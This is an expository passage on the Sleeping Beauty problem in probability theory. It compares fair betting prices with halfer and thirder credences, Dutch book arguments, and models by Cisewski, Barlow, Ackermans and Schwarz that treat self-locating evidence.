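If Beauty's credence is sure to fall when she opens her eyes, a bookmaker might try to sell her a bet at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one. Whether this would work depends on what she should pay for the bet, which Cisewski and colleagues calculate in Appendix B.

Suppose that at every waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and that she pays the same price p whenever she has experience x. After heads she gains 1 − p on a ticket, and after tails she loses p. With a fair coin, her expected gain is zero when

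(1 − p) × f_M(x|H) = p × [f_M(x|T) + f_U(x|T)],

which gives a fair price of

p = f_M(x|H) / [f_M(x|H) + f_M(x|T) + f_U(x|T)].

This is the formula for her credence without the subtracted term g(x,x|T), the probability that she has experience x on both days after tails. Her credence depends only on whether x occurs, but she buys a ticket each time it does, so if it occurs on both days after tails, she loses on two tickets.

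Halfers and thirders should therefore pay the same price, 1/3. Under the thirders' assumption, the two tails terms add up to twice the heads term. Under the halfers' assumption, Tuesday always repeats Monday, so all three terms are equal, which gives the same price. Other assumptions can give other prices. In the earlier example where the drug often causes a stiff neck, a Beauty who wakes with one should pay 1/7, slightly less than her credence of 2/13.

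For a coin that lands heads with probability z, the fair price p under either assumption is z/(2 − z), because Beauty gains 1 − p with probability z and loses 2p with probability 1 − z. If z = 0.6, the price is 0.6/1.4 = 3/7, or about 43 cents. She then gains 57 cents 60% of the time and loses 86 cents 40% of the time, so her expected gain and expected loss are both about 34 cents. Rosenthal gives the same expression, but as Beauty's credence in heads. A halfer's credence in heads is still 0.6, so the halfer thinks heads more likely than tails but should refuse to pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on heads.

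The same calculation applies to a ticket on matching coins in Conitzer's case. The table compares the resulting prices with the credences from uncentered conditioning.

| What Beauty is betting on | Moment | Credence | Fair price at every waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, with colored paper | Before she looks | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads, with colored paper | After she looks | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two coins match | Before she looks | 1/2 | 1/2 |
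| Two coins match | After she looks | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Her credence falls when she looks, but the price doesn't change. A bookmaker who trades with her at these prices can't profit from the predictable fall. In all four rows, however, the price equals the thirder's credence.

### Hitchcock's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Christopher Hitchcock used one in 2004 to argue that Beauty's credence should be 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb give this version in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*. Beauty stakes £15 on tails on Sunday and £10 on heads at each waking, all at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. She loses £5 overall either way. The bookmaker sleeps and takes the drug on the same schedule, so he knows nothing that she doesn't.

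If Beauty insists on winning £20 for a £10 stake at each waking, she avoids the sure loss, gaining £5 after heads and losing £5 after tails. These odds correspond to paying 1/3 for a ticket on heads, so a halfer who uses the fair price in Appendix B also avoids the sure loss.

Bradley and Leitgeb agree that Beauty should bet at these odds but deny that the odds reveal her credence. In one example, someone tosses a fair coin and then offers you a bet on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, both your notes and the bookmaker's are perfect forgeries. You should refuse the bet at any odds, because you can lose real money but win only fake money. Yet the offer looks the same in both cases, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2. They conclude that betting odds are a poor guide to credence when the size or existence of a bet depends on the outcome and the bettor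 can't tell which case she is in.

Bradley and Leitgeb's closest parallel to Beauty involves a hallucination. You seem to receive two offers of a bet on heads. Both are real after tails, but you hallucinate one of them after heads. You should refuse even odds because you would lose a quarter of the stake on average, but your credence in heads should still be 1/2. They call it a small step from here to Beauty, who is asleep on Tuesday after heads instead of hallucinating. A thirder can deny that the step is small, because the hallucinating bettor has two experiences of an offer however the coin landed, while Beauty has one waking after heads and two after tails. Even a thirder who counts experiences therefore gets 1/2 for the bettor. The example shows that the odds you should accept can differ from your credence, which is enough to block Hitchcock's inference, but it doesn't show that a halfer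 has the right credence.

In *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) found Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, but they had other doubts about Hitchcock's argument and offered a new Dutch book for 1/3. As Conitzer describes it, the new book exploits the Lewisian halfer's credence of 2/3 in heads after she learns that it is Monday. For example, she might pay £6 on Sunday for a ticket worth £12 if the coin lands tails, and then £8 on Monday for one worth £12 if it lands heads. She has spent £14 and will collect £12 however the coin lands. The researchers tell her only once that it is Monday, so she can't blame the loss on a repeated bet. But double halfers stay at 1/2 on Monday and would refuse to pay £8, so this book does not work against them.

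Thirders aren't entirely safe from Dutch books either. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* credits Joseph Halpern with one against them, and denies that a halfer's vulnerability to such books makes her irrational. Conitzer notes that a bookmaker could exploit a thirder's fall in credence from 1/2 to 1/3 only by offering bets on Monday but not on Tuesday. He would then be using knowledge that Beauty lacks, and most people wouldn't consider her irrational for losing to him.

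### What the credence is for

A halfer who pays 1/3 for a ticket on heads needs to explain what the credence of 1/2 does, and Yamada offers an explanation in *Laying Sleeping Beauty to Rest*. Suppose you bet that a die will land on an even number, and the rules double your stake whenever you win. A profit of 50% on the stake is then fair, although your credence in an even number is still 1/2. Betting on tails at each of Beauty's wakings is similar, because tails gives her a second winning bet. On this account, the credence measures how likely each outcome is, while the number of bets determines how much is at stake on it. Yamada adds that a thirder who also allowed for the doubled stake would accept a profit of only 25%, which is too low.

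The thirder can avoid this by considering only the bet in front of her. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved that when the payoffs from different wakings add up, a thirder who considers only what her present choice causes will maximize her expected total. A halfer who reasons this way may not. Suppose that at each waking Beauty presses Left, which pays $3 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays $2 if it landed tails. The halfer expects $1.50 from Left and $1 from Right, so she presses Left. But after tails she will press the button twice, so always pressing Right would earn $2 on average, while always pressing Left earns $1.50.

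A halfer who includes both presses in the calculation also chooses Right. In this game, the factor of two can go into either the credence or the payoff, but not both. Conitzer does not think the result settles what Beauty should believe. When payoffs depend on how choices on different days combine, Beauty can earn more with a plainly mistaken credence than with the correct one. In one of Conitzer's games, a Beauty who reverses the odds of a 99-to-1 coin does better than one who has them right.

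Rees suggests in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* that betting odds, not credences, guide rational action in such cases. The uncentered credence still determines the fair price of one kind of bet, in which the researchers cancel duplicates, so that if Beauty buys two tickets after having the same experience twice, only one counts. The g term then returns to the calculation, and the fair price equals the credence from the 2016 formula. This price is 1/2 when the wakings are identical. With colored paper, it is 1/3 after she looks, because a ticket bought on seeing red and one bought on seeing blue are not duplicates.

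So each credence has a bet that fits it, and which bet to use is as unsettled as which credence to hold. Conitzer tried to remove the ambiguity by imagining a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and receives her winnings at once, in chocolate. The amount she would give up for a chance of chocolate should then match her credence exactly. But since she doesn't care about her total winnings, she can't use a calculation made on Sunday to check whether she is giving up too much.

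## Whether Beauty's evidence includes her place in time

The results on betting do not settle what Beauty learns when she wakes. Cisewski and colleagues include in their model only events she could describe on Sunday, such as "I have a stiff neck on Monday" or "I see red paper on at least one of the two days". The model has no event "it is Monday now" or "I am seeing red now", so Beauty has no credence in either. They call this a standard Bayesian account, with no special handling of centered propositions.

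### The case for leaving out "now"

The best reason for the restriction is that ordinary probability theory then works unchanged. Whether Beauty has a stiff neck on Monday doesn't change over time. She therefore avoids the problem faced by Meacham's clock watcher, who has to give up the certainty that it is 9:00. She also doesn't need a rule for dividing her credence between Monday and Tuesday.

The restriction also shows that, in the 2016 model, the halfer and thirder answers each depend on a hidden assumption about how likely Tuesday's experience is to repeat Monday's.

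"Sleeping Beauty's Credences" contrasts Beauty with an absentminded professor who may not know whether it is three o'clock or four, but who isn't reliving an hour he has forgotten. If he has just finished writing a page, he can treat the time he finished as an ordinary unknown quantity, because he finishes that page only once. Beauty may have the same experience twice, and the model represents this directly through g(x,x|T). Not knowing the time is common, but on this view Beauty's case is unusual because her experience may repeat.

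The drawback is that Beauty can wonder what day it is but can't use the model to answer. She can still use it to price a bet on the day. Suppose that at every waking she can buy a ticket for p dollars that pays $1 if it is Monday. She gains 1 − p on Monday and loses p on Tuesday if the coin landed tails. Her expected gain is (1 − p) − p/2, so the fair price is 2/3. That equals the thirder's credence in Monday, but the calculation uses only events she could describe on Sunday.

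### When the researchers tell her it is Monday

Suppose the researchers tell Beauty the day, but only on Monday. In the model, she already knew that x occurs on Monday or Tuesday, and now she knows that x occurs on Monday. Conditioning gives

P(H | x on Monday) = f_M(x|H) / [f_M(x|H) + f_M(x|T)].

Under the halfers' assumption, Monday's experiences have the same distribution after heads as after tails. The two terms are therefore equal, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she learns it is Monday, which makes the model's halfer a double halfer. Lewis reached 2/3 by splitting the credence in tails between the two days, which the model doesn't do. If the experience x occurs at all after tails, it occurs on both days, so learning that it occurs on Monday rules nothing out.

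With Titelbaum's colored paper, the same formula moves Beauty's credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2, as Elga says it should. In both cases her credence ends up equal to the known chance of heads for a coin that the researchers might not have tossed yet. This is an advantage over Lewis's position. Meacham had to change the updating rule to keep a halfer at 1/2 on Monday, but here ordinary conditioning is enough.

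### Adding the day to the model

A halfer who also wants Beauty to have credences about the day faces a harder problem. The mathematician Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, describes each possibility by both the result of the coin and the day on which Beauty finds herself. Let a be her credence that it is Monday and the coin landed heads, and b her credence that it is Monday and the coin landed tails. That leaves 1 − a − b for Tuesday and tails. Barlow considers three principles:

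- Indifference: if Beauty learned that the coin landed tails, she should think the two days equally likely. So b = 1 − a − b.
- Equivalent information: an outside observer phones Beauty's cell on Monday, and she answers. Both now know that it is Monday and that she is awake, and they can share anything else they know. They should therefore agree that the probability of heads is 1/2. So a = b.
- Outside probability: before she learns the day, her credence in heads should equal the coin's known chance. So a = 1/2.

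Indifference and equivalent information give a = b = 1/3, which is Elga's answer. Indifference and the outside probability give a = 1/2 and b = 1/4, which is Lewis's. Equivalent information and the outside probability give a = b = 1/2, so Tuesday has probability zero, which Hawley accepts.

The three principles conflict because the number of wakings depends on the coin. Barlow proved that indifference and equivalent information require Beauty to weight each outcome by its number of wakings. Her credence in heads is then (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3. If she woke twice whichever way the coin landed, the weights would cancel, and all three principles could hold.

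Barlow gives up the outside probability. He argues that in experiments like Beauty's, equivalent information amounts to giving future random events their known chances, and that the researchers can wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. But he notes that "I am in Monday's cell" excludes "I am in Tuesday's cell", even though both cells can be occupied in the same experiment, and that a halfer could use this asymmetry.

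The 2016 model avoids the conflict because it gives Beauty no credence about today's date, so the indifference principle doesn't apply. Under the halfers' assumption, her credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after the phone call, and she satisfies the other two principles without being certain that it is Monday.

But Barlow's model also obeys the ordinary axioms of probability, which weakens the best argument for leaving the day out. Milano (2022), in *Bayesian Beauty*, also puts the problem in a standard Bayesian framework that includes Beauty's location, and traces the dispute to the choice of prior probabilities. A modeler can therefore use centered propositions with ordinary conditioning, but still has to justify the priors.

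A longer draft of Barlow's paper shows how much the thirder's answer depends on the word "this". Suppose Beauty goes through the experiment once a week for a year, with a new coin each week, and on waking knows neither the week nor the day. If she is a thirder, her credence that this week's coin landed heads is 1/3, but her credence that the coin in week 7 landed heads is about 0.497, so she has learned almost nothing about that coin or any other she could have named in advance.

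### "I see red" and "red occurs at some point"

Barlow also directly criticizes the 2016 paper for using an "improper conditioning event". When Beauty sees red, she learns "I see red", which implies that red occurs at some point in the experiment. The 2016 model conditions only on the weaker, implied claim. Someone who sees a die land on six also knows that it landed on an even number, but shouldn't condition on that alone and conclude that the probability of a six is 1/3.

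If Beauty conditions on "I see x" instead, Barlow's thirder measure gives a credence in heads equal to the fair price from the 2016 paper. In the example where the drug often causes a stiff neck, that credence is 1/7 instead of 2/13. Barlow proved that the two ways of conditioning agree when no experience can occur twice, which explains why the thirders' assumption leads to 1/3.

A defender of the 2016 model can reply that the die comparison assumes what is in dispute. Anyone could have described "the die lands on six" beforehand, but no one could have described "I see red now" that way. If centered propositions aren't evidence, "red occurs at some point" is the strongest thing Beauty learns about red. The objector needs a case where leaving out the centered claim gives a clearly wrong answer.

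Barlow finds an example in a paper by the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. They imagine a universe that goes through many cycles. On one theory every cycle is red, and on a rival theory only some are. We observe that ours is red. Hartle and Srednicki conditioned on the claim that someone, in some cycle, observes red. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, almost certainly all with observers, and only one is red on the rival theory. Someone is then almost certain to see red on either theory, so the observation leaves the two about equally likely. Barlow instead gives the rival theory a probability of 1/1,001 on both his halfer and thirder measures, so the case tests self-locating evidence separately from the dispute between 1/2 and 1/3.

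The same problem can arise for Beauty. Suppose she wakes 1,000 times, with her memory erased each time. Every room is red if the coin landed heads, but only one is if it landed tails. If she wakes and notices only that her room is red, uncentered conditioning leaves her credence in heads at 1/2, even though she would see red on only 1 in 1,000 awakenings after tails. Noticing other details would correct her credence, as it does in Conitzer's two-coin case. But it's hard to believe that she needs to notice birdsong or indigestion to work out that the coin probably landed heads.

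Including the day doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. In a case Barlow takes from the philosopher John Pittard, researchers choose one of four sleepers at random as the Waker. They wake her three times in the night, once with each of the others, and erase everyone's memory after each meeting. You are one of the sleepers, and you wake to see Beth beside you. By symmetry, you and Beth are equally likely to be the Waker, but Barlow's halfer measure gives you a probability of only 1/4. Beth knows nothing that you don't, yet by the same reasoning she would assign 1/4 to herself and 3/4 to you. Uncentered conditioning gives the sensible answer of 1/2, because you wake beside Beth at some point only if one of you is the Waker.

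Counting wakings also has a problem. If two theories of the universe are equally plausible but one implies a trillion times as many observers, the thirder measure favors that theory by a trillion to one before anyone has made any astronomical observations. Nick Bostrom used this kind of case, which he called the Presumptuous Philosopher, to argue against the thirder's method. Barlow thinks the halfer's difficulties are more immediate and fundamental.

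Ackermans had already objected to the uncentered model in 2024, but only in a footnote to an article that otherwise sets the 2016 paper aside. In the footnote, Ackermans calls models without self-locating evidence "insufficiently strong" without arguing for this, but the article's main argument shows what such evidence could add.

### Beauty's dreams

In that argument, Beauty has a lucid dream on both Monday and Tuesday morning, so she knows she is dreaming. In the afternoon the researchers wake her if it is Monday or if the coin landed tails. While she dreams, she has no evidence favoring either day or either side of the coin, or connecting the two, so she gives 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin and day. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday. The other three remain equally likely, so her credence in heads is 1/3.

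Ackermans returned to the argument in 2026 and showed that a weaker version still troubles Lewisian halfers. It assumes only that the dreaming Beauty gives heads a credence of 1/2 and thinks it might be Tuesday. If she gives 0.4 to heads-and-Monday and 0.1 to heads-and-Tuesday, waking lowers her credence in heads to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Any positive credence in heads-and-Tuesday brings it below 1/2. Lewisian halfers already condition on "it is Monday", so they can't easily refuse to condition on "the researchers wake me today". Double halfers do refuse, and Ackermans says the argument doesn't refute them.

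The clock problem doesn't arise here, because the day doesn't change between the dream and the waking. The philosopher Joel Pust objects that a thought about "today" is available only at the moment one has it, so Beauty couldn't have had an earlier credence in it. Ackermans replies that "today" can refer to the whole day, in which case she has the same thought at noon and five minutes later.

The dream also avoids Pust's objection to an older argument by Terry Horgan. In that argument, Beauty is already awake and works out what she would believe if she set aside the fact that the researchers had woken her. Pust says that she can't set it aside, because she is certain that she is conscious. A dreaming Beauty is conscious too, but she doesn't yet know whether anyone will wake her.

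In the 2016 model, the dream argument fails if the dreams are all exactly alike and so are the wakings. There are then only two cases, heads and tails, instead of four. Beauty's evidence is that the researchers wake her at some point after such a dream. She already knew this on Sunday, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

If the dreams differ, the model no longer blocks the argument. Suppose Beauty dreams of a purple horse, a dream so unlikely that she can ignore the chance of having it twice. She has two chances at this dream however the coin lands, so her credence in heads is still 1/2 while she dreams. The researchers are sure to wake her from it after tails, but after heads they wake her only if it comes on Monday, which has probability 1/2. When she wakes, her credence in heads is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. This calculation uses only events she could describe on Sunday.

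Beauty's credence in heads wasn't certain to fall from 1/2 to 1/3. She had a 1/4 chance of staying asleep after the horse dream, in which case heads would have been certain. The average of the two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. So a halfer who relies on uncentered conditioning has to insist that her dreams are identical, as well as her wakings.

Another objection to the argument, which Ackermans credits to Darren Bradley, is that the dreaming Beauty isn't required to condition, because the things she might learn don't cover every case. She might learn that the researchers wake her today, but not that they don't, because she would still be asleep. Ackermans answers with an example. You don't know which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin and will kill you in five seconds if it lands heads, unless today is June 1. If you survive, you should be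 nearly sure of tails, even though you could never have learned that you hadn't survived. Conditioning gives heads a probability of 1/31, while the Halfer Rule, which Conitzer criticizes, would leave it at 1/2.

This is a good answer to Bradley's objection, but it gives weaker support to the claim that centered propositions are evidence. Someone who rejects centered evidence can also arrive at 1/31, because the coin toss happens only once and its date can be treated as an ordinary unknown, like the hour at which the professor finished his page.

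A Lewisian halfer can still say that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans replies that remembering a dream is not evidence about the coin. If rational credence depends only on evidence, Beauty should have the same credence with or without the dream.

### Accuracy and the change from Sunday

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends 1/2 using more than the evidence Beauty has when she wakes. If the coin lands tails, she is bound to lose what she learned on Monday, so she can't meet the ideal standards for updating. Schwarz asks which way of updating would maximize the expected accuracy of her new beliefs. In a blog post, *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz says that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if rationality places genuine requirements on how beliefs change over time, and that the answer is 1/3 if it doesn't.

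The result depends on how Beauty combines the accuracy of her credences across wakings. Under the scoring rules that Schwarz uses, her best credence in each possibility is proportional to its weight in the calculation. If she adds up accuracy over all her wakings, the Monday waking after heads and the Monday and Tuesday wakings after tails each have a weight of 1/2, so her best credence in heads is 1/3. If she averages over the two wakings after tails, each of them has a weight of only 1/4, and her best credence in heads is 1/2. Schwarz prefers the average. Choosing between the sum and the average is close to the old choice between counting wakings and counting experiments, and a thirder could ask why an accurate belief on Tuesday should make Monday's count for less.

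Ackermans found that the average depends on details that seem irrelevant. In Schwarz's version of the experiment, the researchers erase Monday's memories only after tails. In Lewis's version, they erase them however the coin lands, so after heads Beauty's Sunday rule must also cover Wednesday. Wednesday then counts in the average and halves Monday's weight, which makes the best credence in heads 1/3. In Elga's version, where the drug also erases the memory of any Tuesday waking, it is 3/7.

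In a more extreme example, Beauty wakes a million times if the coin lands tails. The researchers tell her the date at every waking except those on Monday and Tuesday. When she wakes and isn't told the date, the rule makes her 99.9998% sure of heads, because it assigns almost all the probability of tails to days she can rule out.

Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. The repaired rule gives 1/2 in all of these versions. But if she has lucid dreams, it gives 1/4 to each of the four cases while she dreams, so conditioning on being awake gives her 1/3. Someone who cares only about expected accuracy could accept that dreams make this difference.

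That person has another problem, because on Sunday Beauty should also care how accurate she will be after the researchers tell her it is Monday. If her credence in heads is 1/2 on waking, learning that it is Monday would raise it to 2/3, which is a poor estimate for a fair coin. When Ackermans gives this later belief equal weight and measures inaccuracy by squared error, the best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42.
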